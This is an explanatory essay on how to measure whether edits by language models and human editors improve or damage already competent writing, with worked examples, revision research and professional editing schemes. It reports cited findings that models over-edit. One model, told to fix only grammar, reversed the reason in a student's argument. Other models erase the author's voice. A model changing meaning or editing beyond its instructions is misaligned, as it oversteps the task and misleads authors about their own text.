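# Measuring whether model edits improve or degrade already competent writing

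## What makes an edit an improvement and not just a change?

Large language models now do a great deal of text editing. About two-thirds of the writing requests that people send to ChatGPT ask it to edit, critique or translate text they supply, according to *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*, a United Nations University summary of research on the chatbot's use. Almost any edit helps poor text, but most possible changes to competent text would not improve it, because it already does its job for its readers. An editor, human or model, can always make a competent text look different. Finding out whether it is also better requires a definition of "better" and a way of counting the changes that meet it.

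Take an invented example, a notice that the caretaker of a block of flats might pin up in the hall:

> The water will be off on Thursday from nine until about noon while a plumber replaces the main valve. Please fill a kettle or a jug the night before. The water may run brown for a few minutes afterwards, so don't start the washing machine until it runs clear. If you have a baby or someone ill at home, ring me and I'll bring some bottles up.

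An edit is one separable change to a text, from a comma to a reordered paragraph. It is an improvement if the text then serves its purpose, its readers and its author's intention better than before. Changing "until it runs clear" to "until the water runs clear" is an improvement because readers could briefly take "it" to mean the washing machine. Changing "about noon" to "around noon" is a neutral change, which makes the text neither better nor worse. A degradation makes the text serve its purpose, readers or author worse. Deleting "about", so that the water is off "from nine until noon", makes the sentence shorter and firmer, but it is a degradation because the plumber promised no exact time and the caretaker wrote "about" for that reason. Restraint is leaving a text as it is when no available edit would improve it, as with the sentence about the kettle.

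### Better for a purpose, a reader and an author

These verdicts apply to a hallway notice and would change if the managing agent filed the same paragraph as a record of works. A later reader would have no use for "ring me" and would need the hours the plumber actually worked instead of "about noon". Correctness also depends on context. Haar's *Definitions and Distinctions*, a survey of how scholars of writing define revision, gives the example of students who learn in one class to avoid acronyms and then have trouble with engineering papers, where acronyms are common.

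The definitions in Haar's survey use different standards for judging a revision. For Linda Flower, good revision takes prose that follows the writer's own train of thought and reorganises it for a reader. Jill Fitzgerald's standard is the writer's intention. The writer compares the intended text with the text on the page and acts on the difference. Fitzgerald's definition puts an outside editor at a disadvantage, because the editor can see only the text on the page.

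The yardsticks often agree, as they do in the washing machine example. When they disagree, a rating scheme has to favour one of them. Afrin and Litman (2019), in *Annotation and Classification of Sentence-level Revision Improvement*, had seven crowd workers label each of 940 revised sentences from student essays as Better or NotBetter. Their guidelines call a revision better if it adds information or evidence that strengthens the point, or if it is more precise, easier to understand, or correct in grammar and spelling. A reader can judge all of these from the sentence without knowing what the student meant, so "until noon" would rate as more precise than "until about noon" even if the student meant "about noon".

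The NotBetter label also covers both revisions that made a sentence worse and revisions with no significant effect. Majority votes put 16.6% of the revisions in this category, but that figure doesn't show how many did harm. One student had only added "Also" to the start of a sentence about the atmosphere of a conversation. Four raters voted NotBetter and three voted Better. One rater thought either version was fine, while another imagined a context in which the added word would help the flow. Neither had seen the surrounding paragraph. The translator Brian Mossop wrote in *A Procedure for Self-Revision* (1982) that a revision that looks good by itself is no improvement if it fails in context.

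An edit may also please a reader while losing the author's meaning. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) quotes a student who argued that perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars, since their perks do not outweigh the cons. A Claude Haiku model, told to correct only the grammar, changed the reason to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" but kept the conclusion that America is not ready. The new sentence is grammatical, but its reason now supports the opposite conclusion, and the student's "perhaps" is missing.

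Asking the author does not fully settle whether an edit is an improvement. In an experiment by the same researchers, 100 people wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness, some of them with access to a chatbot. Heavy users of the chatbot reported that their essays were less creative and much less in their own voice, yet they were about as satisfied with them as the people who wrote unaided. They used an older model, GPT-4o mini, and had it generate much of the text, so the finding does not apply directly to editing a finished draft. Still, it shows that people can be satisfied with a text that sounds less like them, and an evaluation that records only satisfaction will miss that loss of voice.

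### Repair rate and harm rate

Editors first decide where to edit, and judging edits one at a time leaves out that decision. A passage may or may not need editing, and the editor may change it or leave it alone, so there are four possible cases.

| | Editor changes it | Editor leaves it alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Passage needs a change** | Repair, if the change works | Missed fault |
| **Passage is sound** | Neutral change or degradation | Restraint |

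Each row has its own rate:

- Repair rate = faulty passages the editor made better ÷ all faulty passages
- Harm rate = sound passages the editor made worse ÷ all sound passages

The untouched original is a useful comparison for an editor's work because it scores zero on both repair and harm, while an editor who rewrites everything may score well on repair and badly on harm. When an evaluation scores the original as if it were an editor's output, it is called the no-change baseline. *IndicQE-APE* (2026), a benchmark for correcting machine translations in Indian languages, includes this baseline under the label "do-nothing". It tested editing systems on four language pairs, and no system beat the baseline on any pair except English–Hindi. However, the scores it used favour editors who change little.

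Neither rate identifies edits that make a faulty passage even worse. These edits count as failures to repair but don't enter the harm rate, so a careful evaluator records them separately.

To fill in the table, someone must decide which row a passage belongs to before looking at the edit. *To Revise or Not to Revise* (2023) treats this decision as a separate task, judging whether a claim from an argument needs further revision or is already phrased about as well as it can be. Earlier research asked which of two versions was better, but a writer can't learn from such a comparison when to stop revising. *LangMark* (2025), a dataset for correcting machine translations, also separates segments that need changes from those best left alone.

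The sorting is never quite final, since an editor may find a real fault that the annotators overlooked. Unless the benchmark is then revised, a good correction is counted as damage to a sound passage. In *CLFEC* (Kai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of errors in professional Chinese prose, when a model proposed a worthwhile correction that was missing from the annotators' list, they either added it or fixed the fault in both the test text and the answer key.

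Research on human revisers has used similar categories. In *Developing assessment instruments*, Van Rensburg (2017) gave 30 revisers the same Afrikaans translation of a history examination paper and sorted the results into necessary changes, unnecessary changes, errors overlooked and errors introduced. In the 259 words she analysed, the average reviser made 11.23 necessary changes and overlooked 14.63 errors, a repair rate of about 43%. The average reviser also made 5.43 unnecessary changes and introduced 2.73 errors. These last two figures do not yield a harm rate because the scheme does not count sound passages, including those that revisers correctly left alone.

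### Why competent writing is the hard case

Van Rensburg's draft had roughly one error for every ten words. An editor that improves a draft like that can still damage competent writing, which has far fewer errors.

Suppose 10 sentences in a text of 100 have a fault. An editor repairs all 10 but spoils one in eight of the other 90, or about 11. If spoiling a sentence does as much harm as repairing one does good, the edited text is slightly worse than the original. The table shows how the same editor would affect texts of different quality.

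| Faulty sentences in 100 | Repaired | Spoiled (one in eight of the rest) | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 75 | 3 | +72 |
| 25 | 25 | 9 | +16 |
| 10 | 10 | 11 | −1 |
| 2 | 2 | 12 | −10 |

The editor's skill is the same in every row. In general, if *r* is the repair rate, *h* is the harm rate and *f* is the share of sentences that are faulty, repairs outnumber harms only when *rf* is greater than *h*(1 − *f*), that is, when *f* is greater than *h*/(*r* + *h*). For this editor, the threshold is one faulty sentence in nine. If the repair rate drops to one half, the threshold rises to one in five.

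*Grammatical Error Correction in Low Error Density Domains* (Flachs, Lacroix and colleagues, 2020) shows the same effect in real systems for grammatical error correction (GEC), the automatic correction of errors in sentences. The researchers collected text from ordinary websites and had experts mark the errors. About a quarter of the sentences contained an error, compared with about three-quarters in a standard test set of essays by language learners. The researchers then varied the proportion of faulty sentences by adding or removing correct ones. Recall, the share of errors that a system corrects, did not change, but precision, the share of a system's corrections that are right, depended heavily on this proportion. Error density did not explain all of the variation, since precision still differed between kinds of text when the proportion of faulty sentences was equal. The systems are old,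 but Kai and colleagues find that current language models also lose precision as their input contains fewer errors.

Published prose can lie close to the bottom row of the table. Kai and colleagues ran three commercial proofreading products over two million characters of professional Chinese text, mostly from government websites, and confirmed by hand an average of 4.06 errors per 10,000 characters. At 40 characters per sentence, that is about 4 faulty sentences in 250, so an editor who repaired all 4 would need to spoil fewer than one in sixty of the sound sentences to do more good than harm. The true number of faults is surely higher, because the count includes only errors that the products flagged and ignores punctuation, weak arguments and clumsy emphasis. Even with several times as many faults, an editor who spoils one sound sentence in eight would be unlikely to repair more sentences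 than they spoil.

Human professionals can also introduce more errors than they correct. *Empirical studies of revision* (Mossop, 2007) reviews an experiment by Louise Brunette and colleagues in which professional translators revised French translations without comparing them with the English originals. They corrected 81 errors, introduced 89 and missed 890. The draft had plenty of errors to fix, but the translators corrected so few that a modest number of new errors outnumbered the corrections.

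### What a neutral change costs

The net gains above count a neutral change as zero, but for the author it is a small loss. The caretaker who gets the notice back has to find "around noon", compare it with "about noon" and decide that the difference doesn't matter. Deleting "about" is an equally small edit that does matter, and the more harmless swaps there are around it, the easier it is to accept without checking. Bigger edits are harder to check. *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) reports that models asked to improve scientific abstracts made larger edits than human writers did, and warns that the mismatch is difficult to verify by eye and can compound over a session.

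*Over-editing*, changing more than the task or the faults in the text call for, can also degrade a text even if a judge would mark no single edit as harmful. Changing "don't" to "do not" in the notice does residents no harm. But if "I'll" also becomes "I will" and "ring me" becomes "please telephone the caretaker", the notice seems to come from the managing agent and no longer sounds like the person who was offering to carry bottles upstairs. In *Voice Under Revision* (2026), three recent models revised 300 personal narratives. Instructions to preserve the author's voice made the changes smaller but mostly left their direction the same, and were less effective at protecting contractions and first-person words.

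Some features that make a voice recognisable may look like faults. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), participants edited model-written text towards their own style, and a classifier scored how acceptable the language was before and after. Edits that lowered the score tended to bring the text closer to human writing in general, and closer still to the participant's own. The analysis was exploratory, but it gives a reason to be wary of an editor who corrects every departure from standard usage.

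Mossop warns that large numbers of unnecessary changes also lead to poor working relationships. The *Community Translation Revision Guidelines* (2024), from the Australian Institute of Interpreters and Translators (AUSIT), quote this warning and tell revisers to identify only what they judge to be errors, not personal preferences. Those who score revisions disagree about how heavily to count unnecessary changes. Mossop's 2007 review recounts that Peter Arthern, who headed a translation service for European institutions, at first scored an unnecessary change as a third of a serious error and later left it out of the formula. Van Rensburg put a penalty back in, arguing that somebody pays for the wasted time.

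### Three kinds of judge

Evaluators can use human readers, automatic scores or a model judge to decide which cell of the table each passage falls into. Readers compare the two versions and choose one, ideally in a blind comparison, where they don't know which is the original. Automatic scores measure how closely the edited text matches a human editor's version, called a reference, or estimate its quality with some other formula. A model judge is a language model that scores a text or picks the better of two versions. It is fast and cheap, but its judgments may not match those of the reader or the author.

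## How do expert and novice writers revise differently?

From the 1970s, researchers studied revision by collecting successive drafts from skilled and unskilled writers and classifying the changes between them. Some also recorded what the writers were thinking. This work is relevant to evaluating model edits because leaving good passages alone depends on judging whether they need changing, and skilled revisers judge this better than novices do. Much of the work also relies on counting changes, which is a poor guide to whether a text improved.

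### Changing words and changing arguments

*Revision Strategies of Student Writers and Experienced Adult Writers* (Sommers, 1980) compared 20 first-year university students with 20 experienced adult writers, including journalists, editors and academics. Each person wrote an expressive, an explanatory and a persuasive essay and rewrote each twice, producing nine drafts. Sommers interviewed the writers about their revisions and asked them to suggest changes to a composition by an anonymous author.

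Sommers coded every change in the essays by operation (deletion, substitution, addition or reordering) and by level (word, phrase, sentence or theme). By "theme" she meant the extended statement of one idea. From the interviews, she worked out what concerned each writer most and whether those priorities shifted between drafts.

The students mainly changed words. Most didn't use the term "revision", which they thought of as their teachers' word, and talked instead about scratching out or marking out. One went to a thesaurus whenever a word seemed bland. They worried about repetition, but they would replace a word that came up twice and overlook two passages that made the same point. A reviser like this would notice that two sentences in the caretaker's notice from the previous section begin with "The water" and change one to "The supply", which wouldn't help readers.

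The students stopped revising when they could find no broken rule. They applied rules such as "never begin a sentence with a conjunction" whether or not they suited the text. Students who felt inspired, and whose sentences came easily, saw no reason to revise. Yet when Sommers asked why they had not changed more, the typical answer began "I knew something larger was wrong", but the students didn't think moving words around would fix it.

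This stopping rule let students stop while they could still sense a fault in the argument, and it can also lead a reviser to change a sound sentence. For example, the caretaker's notice ends with "I'll bring some bottles up". A student who has learned never to end a sentence with a preposition might mistake "up" for one and rearrange the words, although no resident would have had trouble reading the original.

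The experienced writers talked about finding a framework, pattern or design for their argument. Their first drafts were often scattered attempts to work out what they wanted to say, and they used the next draft to see how the parts fitted together. After that they thought about the reader. One, writing about the energy crisis, replaced public examples with private ones because they would be less controversial and so more persuasive. These writers used all four operations at all four levels, but most of their changes were at the sentence level, and they were mainly additions and deletions.

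The experienced writers left most questions of vocabulary and style until later drafts. One said she held back her urge to edit in the first two drafts, then held back new ideas in the third so that she would finish.

The experienced writers in Sommers's study made changes when they saw a mismatch between what they intended and what a reader would find on the page, but they were less clear about when to stop. One felt able to go on rewriting forever and liked the idea that a piece of writing is abandoned, never finished. None of the definitions of revision that Sommers quotes from these writers includes a test for when a text is good enough. The study is therefore good evidence about what experienced writers look for, but weak evidence that they know when to leave a text alone.

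Sommers also counted and classified changes without having anyone rate whether the essays improved, and she describes the patterns without giving totals. Guislain (1988), in *Revision*, a master's report that reviews this research, notes that Sommers assumed the experienced writers' essays were better, and considers that assumption probably safe. It is safe enough for whole essays, but it does not extend to individual changes, some of which may have been neutral or harmful.

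Schooling may explain part of the contrast. Sommers thought the students revised in the narrow, predictable way their teachers had taught them. Guislain cites a 1979 survey of 248 first-year students in which about 70% said they had seldom or never had to revise beyond correcting errors.

### Sorting changes by their effect on meaning

Sommers's categories record how large a change is and how the writer made it, but not whether it altered the meaning. In 1981 Lester Faigley and Stephen Witte published a taxonomy that records changes in meaning. Williams (2018) calls it the most widely used and adapted method for measuring revision quantitatively. According to Guislain, surface changes neither add nor remove information, while text-base changes do one or the other. The taxonomy divides each group in two.

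| Class of change | How to recognise it | Example in the caretaker's notice |
|---|---|---|
| Formal (surface) | It affects spelling, tense, punctuation, abbreviation or format | "Thursday" becomes "Thurs." |
| Meaning-preserving (surface) | The words differ but the content is the same | "replaces the main valve" becomes "puts in a new main valve" |
| Microstructure (text-base) | The content changes, but a summary of the text would not | "a kettle or a jug" becomes "a kettle" |
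| Macrostructure (text-base) | A summary of the text would have to change | A new sentence asks residents to stay at home so that the plumber can get in |

Every class except formal changes includes six operations: adding, deleting, substituting, reordering, spreading one unit's material over several, and merging several units into one.

An evaluator can use the taxonomy to describe what an editor tends to do, but still needs someone to judge whether each change helped, because the class of an edit does not determine whether it is an improvement. Deleting "about" from "about noon" is a microstructure change of a single word, and it misleads the residents. Replacing "it" with "the water" in the sentence about the washing machine is only a meaning-preserving change, but it improves the sentence.

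Faigley and Witte compared revisions by six inexperienced students, six advanced students and six expert adults. The inexperienced students made mostly surface changes. The experts made fewer changes than the advanced students, so the amount of revision did not simply rise with skill. When the experts revised the inexperienced students' essays, they differed from the students chiefly in making more macrostructure changes. With only six people in each group, one unusually heavy reviser could shift the result, so these comparisons are suggestive at best.

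Faigley and Witte were cautious about attributing the differences to skill. How much and how a writer revises also depends on the reason for writing, the genre, medium, length and level of formality, and how well the writer knows the subject and audience. They suggested that writing skill might partly be the ability to respond to these circumstances. By this standard, a revision of any size succeeds if it makes the text suit its situation better.

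### Does revising more make the writing better?

Many writing teachers believed that revising more leads to better writing. Guislain quotes the writer and teacher Donald Murray, who held that rewriting separates the professional from the amateur. Charles Stallard's 1974 study seemed to support this. He compared 15 good student writers with 15 students chosen at random, and the good writers spent longer on their work and made more revisions, including more substantial ones, but most of their changes were to surface features and single words. The comparison also can't show that revising made their writing good, since they may have planned more carefully or cared more about the task.

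In Richard Beach's 1976 study, evaluators sorted 26 college students into extensive revisers and non-revisers by how much they had changed two essays. The extensive revisers treated a first draft as something to clarify and reformulate, and they were better at standing back from their own text. The non-revisers saw revision mainly as surface editing. The study is sometimes read as support for heavy revision, but nobody rated the quality of the drafts, so it does not show which group wrote better essays.

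Barbara Hansen's article *Rewriting Is a Waste of Time* reached the opposite conclusion from Murray's. She followed 49 students for a semester and found no significant difference in progress between those who rewrote their compositions and those who only corrected them. Guislain objects that the students who only corrected their work had also learned about revision through class discussion, and that all the students wrote in class, which may have limited what rewriting could achieve.

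Lillian Bridwell's 1980 study is more informative because she had independent evaluators rate both drafts. A hundred students in their last year of high school spent one class period describing a place and another revising the description. Of their changes, 57% were at the surface or word level. The second drafts were longer and were rated higher than the first, but the amount of revision was a poor guide to quality. One of the least revised papers was rated highly, and ratings of the most heavily revised papers ranged from the top of the scale to the bottom.

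Bridwell's results thus support the claim that revising can improve a text, but not that more revision produces a better one. They don't show that heavy revision is harmful either. A weak first draft needs more work than a strong one, so a heavily revised paper with a low rating may still have improved a great deal. An evaluator has to compare the two versions of each paper to find out, because the final draft's rating depends on the quality of the original as well as the revision.

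Witte argued that writers also revise in their heads, before they write anything down. Someone who has already sorted out the argument will have less to repair in the draft. Carol Berkenkotter studied Murray at work and found that he spent more time planning and editing than revising. Changes on the page are therefore a poor measure of skill, since a lightly revised draft may come from a writer who did the hard thinking first or from one who saw nothing wrong.

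Revision can also make a text worse. In a case study by Thomas Newkirk, a student left out important detail for fear of boring the audience. Like Sommers's experienced writers, the student thought about readers, but misjudged what those readers wanted.

### Detecting, diagnosing and choosing

To explain such differences, Linda Flower, John Hayes and colleagues studied what happens before a writer changes anything. They asked people to think aloud as they worked, and used the transcripts to build a model of revision, which they published in 1986 and developed further in 1987. Guislain describes these steps:

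1. *Define the task.* The reviser forms an idea, usually unspoken, of what revising this text involves and what matters most.
2. *Evaluate the text.* The reviser reads both to understand the text and to find problems in it.
3. *Represent the problem.* This may go no further than detection, a sense that something is wrong. In a diagnosis, the reviser recognises the problem as one of a familiar kind.
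4. *Choose a strategy.* The reviser can ignore the problem, put it off, look for more information, rewrite the passage, or revise it with a remedy that fits the diagnosis.

An editor who stumbles over "don't start the washing machine until it runs clear" has detected a problem but, without diagnosing it, can only rewrite the sentence and hope the problem goes away. An editor who also sees that "it" could refer to the machine has diagnosed the problem and can fix it by replacing one word.

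The problems revisers find depend on how they read. Readers need only know grammar to find a grammatical error, but they have to infer the writer's intent to notice bad organisation and think about the audience to notice the wrong tone. Novices are less likely to do either, so they find fewer problems. They also tend to rely on a few rules, while experts consider the purpose of the particular text.

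Ignoring a problem can be a sensible choice. Experts sometimes did it deliberately, but inexperienced writers often did it because they had no other strategy. The sentence stays the same in both cases, and a list of changes doesn't record any decision to leave text alone. Other models also allow for inaction. In Bridwell's, a writer can notice a mismatch between text and intention and decide not to change anything. Jill Fitzgerald's definition of revision, which Haar quotes, likewise puts a decision about what "could or should be changed" before the change itself.

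Ignoring a problem differs from restraint because the ignored passage does have something wrong with it. The two overlap when every available repair would be more trouble than the fault. For example, it may not be worth reprinting a notice that is already on the wall to fix a slightly clumsy sentence.

Becker, in *A Review of Writing Model Research Based on Cognitive Processes*, describes an experiment that Flower and colleagues ran with students, teachers and professional writers. A college coach had written to a colleague about taking part in college sports, and participants had to turn the letter into a handout for first-year students. Expert writers detected only 58% of the problems the researchers had planted in the letter, but 91% were gone from their finished handouts.

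So at least three-quarters of the problems the experts did not detect disappeared anyway. (Even if they removed every problem they detected, the other 33 percentage points must have come from the undetected 42%.) Flower and colleagues suggested that an expert who finds a problem with the whole text may prioritize it and stop looking for smaller ones, and that an expert who finds a great many problems may decide it is quicker to rewrite the text from scratch. The true detection rate may also have been higher than 58%, since thinking aloud captures only part of what a writer thinks and the experts may have noticed problems without mentioning them.

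Rewriting made sense here because a letter to a colleague does not work as a handout for students. The same method would have replaced sound sentences along with faulty ones in a text that already suited its readers. The result also means that a high repair rate in a test with planted faults need not mean that the editor found them.

The students had more trouble finding the problems, and they added many new ones as they rewrote. Becker explains that novices choose to rewrite because it looks easier, although they must then plan and word new text while keeping the whole task in mind. Experts can more often recognise a problem as a familiar pattern and recall a remedy. Flower and colleagues compared this with chess, where a study had found that masters looked no further ahead than ordinary players but planned better moves.

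Research with children also suggests that noticing a problem is easier than saying what it is. Marlene Scardamalia and Carl Bereiter divided revision into comparing the text with what the writer intended, diagnosing any mismatch, and changing the text. They tested this scheme on 90 pupils in the fourth, sixth and eighth grades. After each sentence, the child picked one of 11 ready-made evaluations, explained the choice, picked one of six tactics and tried to carry it out. Guislain reports that the children's evaluations were mostly appropriate, but only the eighth-graders could, on average, give appropriate reasons for them. According to Becker, 74% of the children thought the procedure made writing easier, yet their revisions usually did not improve the text.

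### Revising texts with known faults

Most comparisons of how experts and novices revise don't account for what the texts needed. Vigneau, Diguer and colleagues (1997), in *La révision de texte*, considered this the main weakness of the earlier research. Experts may revise the deeper structure of their own drafts because that is where their remaining problems are, while novices may have too many surface errors to get that far. In that case, a difference between the drafts would look like a difference between the writers' methods.

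Vigneau and colleagues therefore gave the same four stories to 35 pupils in the final year of secondary school in Quebec and to 8 experienced teachers of French. Each story was 740 to 800 words long and contained planted problems. One had only surface errors, such as misspellings. Another had confusing passages, such as a pronoun that could refer to more than one person. The third had missing or inconsistent details, such as a bicycle that was red at the start and blue at the end. The fourth mixed all three kinds of problem. The participants had to correct any problems they found, and did not know how the researchers had categorized the problems.

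| Planted problems | Corrected by pupils | Corrected by teachers |
|---|---|---|
| 45 surface errors | 31.5% | 81.2% |
| 15 confusing passages | 34.7% | 67.6% |
| 8 missing or inconsistent details | 25.0% | 46.9% |

The teachers corrected a larger share of every kind of problem than the pupils did, and their lead was largest on surface errors, which novices are said to concentrate on. The teachers' correction rate also fell less as problems got harder, from about 85% on the easiest surface errors and confusing passages to 75% on the hardest, while the pupils' rate fell from 44% to 24%.

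Vigneau and colleagues concluded that experts stand out less for revising deeply than for revising at the level that suits the problem. When teachers corrected a surface error, they used a surface change 97% of the time, compared with 88% for pupils. When correcting confusing passages, teachers chose the right level 95% of the time and pupils 87%. These differences are real but small compared with those in the table. Pupils had more trouble correcting problems at all than choosing the right level.

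The study left out macrostructure problems because the researchers found them hard to separate from microstructure problems. It therefore cannot show that experts have no special skill in reshaping an argument. Sommers's experienced writers were most concerned with such problems. The study does show that experts don't make deep changes out of habit, since they usually fix a comma problem by changing the comma.

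Both groups usually corrected a problem in a way that disturbed the text as little as possible. This is close to a minimal edit, the smallest change that repairs a given fault. Vigneau and colleagues suspected that people edit more sparingly when the text is someone else's.

When pupils failed to correct a problem, they had usually left it unchanged. They left alone 64% of the surface errors, 58% of the confusing passages and 69% of the missing or inconsistent details. On these planted problems, a score based only on how little an editor changed would have ranked the pupils above their teachers, even though the text the pupils left alone needed correcting.

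The researchers did not analyse what either group did to the sound passages, so the study does not show how often revision made those passages worse. They thought the pupils might have spent much of their time trying to correct text that had nothing wrong with it. If so, the teachers' advantage was greater than the table shows.

In *Revising Strategies for Different Text Types*, Roussey, Piolat and Guercin (1990) scored the whole text, not just the faults. They wrote a short narrative and a short description about dolphins, then added six errors to each. Some errors were inside a statement, while others affected the order or choice of statements. Forty-eight ten-year-olds and 48 adults each tried to repair one of the texts by moving words and statements on a screen. The score was the distance between the revised text and the original, so moving a sound statement to the wrong place could worsen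 the score.

| Distance from the sound text (lower is better) | Narrative | Description |
|---|---|---|
| Disturbed text before revision | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Less expert children | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| More expert children | 0.13 | 0.33 |
| Less expert adults | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| More expert adults | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The first row is a no-change baseline. Seven of the children and one adult failed to improve on it, and the less expert children as a group barely did. The more expert children were nearly as good as the more expert adults on the narrative but much worse on the description. Roussey and colleagues attribute this to knowledge, since ten-year-olds know how a story should go but are less sure how a description should be organised. Revisers have trouble diagnosing problems in a text when they lack a clear idea of what it should be like.

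The experiment had a correct answer only because the researchers had taken a sound text and damaged it. An ordinary draft could have several good revisions, and measuring distance from any one of them would penalise the others. People also worked in different orders. Among the 52 revisers who had come close to the sound version, the researchers looked for set strategies, such as correcting everything in one pass or fixing small problems before large ones, but only 28 fitted any of them.

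### Why experts change their own drafts so much

Experts don't seem especially sparing with their own work. One of Sommers's experienced writers described crossing out three pages, writing two, crossing out a fourth, rewriting it, and calling the result a draft. If skilled writers revise their own text this heavily, it may seem odd to treat restraint as a mark of skilled editing.

But such a draft is not yet competent writing, because its author is still working out what to argue. Discarding three pages may be the right repair. In Scardamalia and Bereiter's scheme, a writer who finds a mismatch between text and intention can also resolve it by changing the intention, which someone editing another person's finished text is not free to do.

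The size of an edit is therefore a bad measure of its quality. A penalty for large changes would fall on the work that experienced writers considered most important, while rewarding deep changes would favour the students who rewrote the coach's letter and filled it with new problems. Experts also made sweeping changes to that letter, but they could do so because they had recognised what was wrong with it as a whole.

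The research supports diagnosing a problem before changing the text more than it supports keeping edits small. For any edit, an evaluator can ask what was wrong with the original and which reader it would have troubled. For example, an editor who replaces "it" with "the water" can answer that "it" was ambiguous and might have confused residents, while an editor who replaces "The water" with "The supply" can answer only that two sentences began with the same words. But the diagnosis can also be wrong, as it was when Newkirk's student thought the detail would bore readers.

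## How do professional editors decide to leave a sentence alone?

Handbooks advise editors to change a sentence only if it needs changing, and clients often limit the kinds of change they want. Some editors can say why a change was necessary, but others also replace sound wording with what they would have written.

### Working on someone else's text

An editor can't decide what an author meant, and may not know. The caretaker's notice says the water will be off "on Thursday". An editor may suspect that residents will wonder which Thursday, but only the caretaker can supply the date. Janssen, Raven and colleagues (2026), in *Can ChatGPT Do the Same?*, describe two strategies from earlier research for such problems. The editor can hand the problem back to the author, or ask for information and solve it with the author. A list of changes would omit the editor's query, although it may be the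 most useful thing the editor did. An evaluation should therefore record queries separately from changes and missed faults.

Distance from a text can help. One writing teacher in Horning's case study in *Professional Writers and Revision* could sometimes see the structure of another person's writing more easily than that of her own. But Mossop notes that people revising someone else's translation are tempted to substitute their own wording, which doesn't happen in self-revision.

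Revisers who know what kinds of error to look for can still give in to this temptation. Mossop writes in the handbook chapter *Revision procedures* that they also need principles for deciding whether to make a change at all. Van Rensburg quotes two of his rules: to ask whether a sentence "needs to be improved", not whether it can be, and to leave the text alone when in doubt. An editor who would have written "discoloured" where the caretaker wrote "brown" can probably argue that the sentence could be better, but would struggle to argue that it needed the change.

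### Agreeing how much to change

Editors and clients can also agree in advance on a "level of edit", which sets out the kinds of change the editor may make. Robert Van Buren and Mary Fran Buehler developed an influential scheme at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. *The levels of edit, second edition* divides editing into nine types and combines them into five cumulative levels. According to *Bringing measurability and clarity to the nine editing tasks*, the lowest level covers only coordination and policy, and editors work on the language only at the top two. Each manuscript gets a level number, which Buehler says authors, managers and editors all understand.

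*Levels of Edit*, the current scheme at NLR, a United States national laboratory, has four levels. A "fatal-flaw" edit corrects typing, spelling and grammar and checks the numbering of pages and figures. A light edit also covers citations and house style. In a moderate edit, the editor also suggests other wording and identifies problems with organisation. A heavy edit includes rewriting for the intended audience, adding or removing content, and restructuring.

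Under this scheme, one sentence from the caretaker's notice could receive two quite different treatments:

| Level | Result |
|---|---|
| Light | The water may run brown for a few minutes afterwards, so don't start the washing machine until it runs clear. |
| Heavy | When the water comes back on, it may be brown for a few minutes. Run a tap until the water is clear before you start the washing machine. |

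The light edit changes nothing, because the ambiguous "it" is not an error of spelling, grammar or house style. An editor who noticed it could still mention it to the caretaker. The heavy edit removes the ambiguity and adds instructions for checking the water. If the caretaker had asked for a light edit, the heavy one would be over-editing, even if residents found it clearer.

An evaluator therefore has to establish the level of editing before deciding whether an editor changed too much. Even a heavy edit doesn't require rewriting every sentence, since NLR qualifies most of the larger tasks with "if needed" or "as needed". These schemes are agreements about what work an editor will do, and they are not evidence that one level of editing serves readers better than another.

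### What experienced editors kept in a heavy rewrite

Janssen and colleagues asked three editors from one Dutch agency, each with at least 20 years' experience, to rewrite four business letters and emails of 13 to 29 sentences. They recorded the editors' screens and interviewed them immediately afterwards. They told the editors to make each text "a good letter/email", which in effect asked for a heavy edit. They kept the instruction broad because, they say, clients never give editors anything more specific.

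One letter, from a company that provides occupational health services, told an employer how to claim benefits for an employee going on maternity leave. An editor the researchers call Ann thanked the employer for the notification, cut a stiff opening phrase, added headings in the form of questions and explained that the leave gets longer if the baby is late. She told the researchers that she looks for the most important message and puts it at the top. All three editors read the letter through before changing anything and aimed for language an intermediate reader could follow. Another editor, Hank, said he would ask the company in a real job whether it should send the letter at all.

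Even with this much freedom, Ann left some sentences alone. Two that explain how and when to apply for the main benefit differ from the original only by a hyphen. Both are short, plain instructions that an employer could already follow. Almost all the reasons Janssen and colleagues report from the interviews are for changing something, so their study offers little evidence of how Ann recognised that these sentences were good enough.

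Janssen and colleagues conclude that Ann preserved the letter's content and that the editors introduced no factual errors, but comparing the two versions suggests that this is too generous. Ann's version omits the original's advice that the employer agree with the employee on when she would return and for how many hours. It also no longer says that sickness before the leave has to be related to the pregnancy. Where the original said "it will be determined" which benefit the employee would receive, Ann wrote "we determine", as if the company made the decision. She may have had good reasons for some of these changes. If she had written down a reason for each one, a client could have checked them.

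The editors' versions used fewer unfamiliar words than the originals, according to readability software. The researchers did not test any version on employers, so the study can't show whether the rewritten letters worked better.

### Editors' reasons for making changes

For *Professional Editing Strategies Used by Six Editors* (2007), Jocelyne Bisaillon filmed six professional editors working on different documents. They usually read a text three or four times, with different aims, according to *Le poids des mots*, a university news report in ULaval nouvelles. In 84% of the cases where they detected a problem, they relied on knowledge they were sure of. In the other cases, they had an imperfect grasp of a rule or didn't know the answer, and some of those problems were only potential ones. An editor who looks up a doubtful usage and finds it correct leaves the sentence as it was.

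The more experienced editors thought more about the reader and were more willing to rewrite. Each editor had a different document, so some of this difference may have come from the texts. Bisaillon tells her students that editors should always be able to justify their choices.

Editors given the same text can disagree widely about what to change. Harwood (2018), in *What do proofreaders of student writing do to a master's essay?*, gave 14 proofreaders the same essay by a student writing in a second language. They explained their decisions aloud as they worked, and each made between 113 and 472 interventions, including comments to the student. Moira, who intervened least, made 29 changes to the text and 84 comments, while Jackie, who intervened most, made 472 changes and no comments.

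Jackie, a proofreader, changed "composition structure" to "the structure of the composition". She told Harwood that this was "not a necessary change" but was "more like I would say it". She also made 14 changes to a confusing sentence that another proofreader, Helena, underlined and left for the student to rewrite. Helena thought it unethical to do a student's work for them, so leaving the sentence alone doesn't mean she thought it was sound.

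The essay had received a bare pass, and only one of the proofreaders, Jackie, had any formal training in proofreading, so the amount of editing might vary less among trained editors working on competent prose. More editing was not always safer, because some proofreaders introduced errors. One rewrote a passage about direct and indirect feedback and lost the distinction between them.

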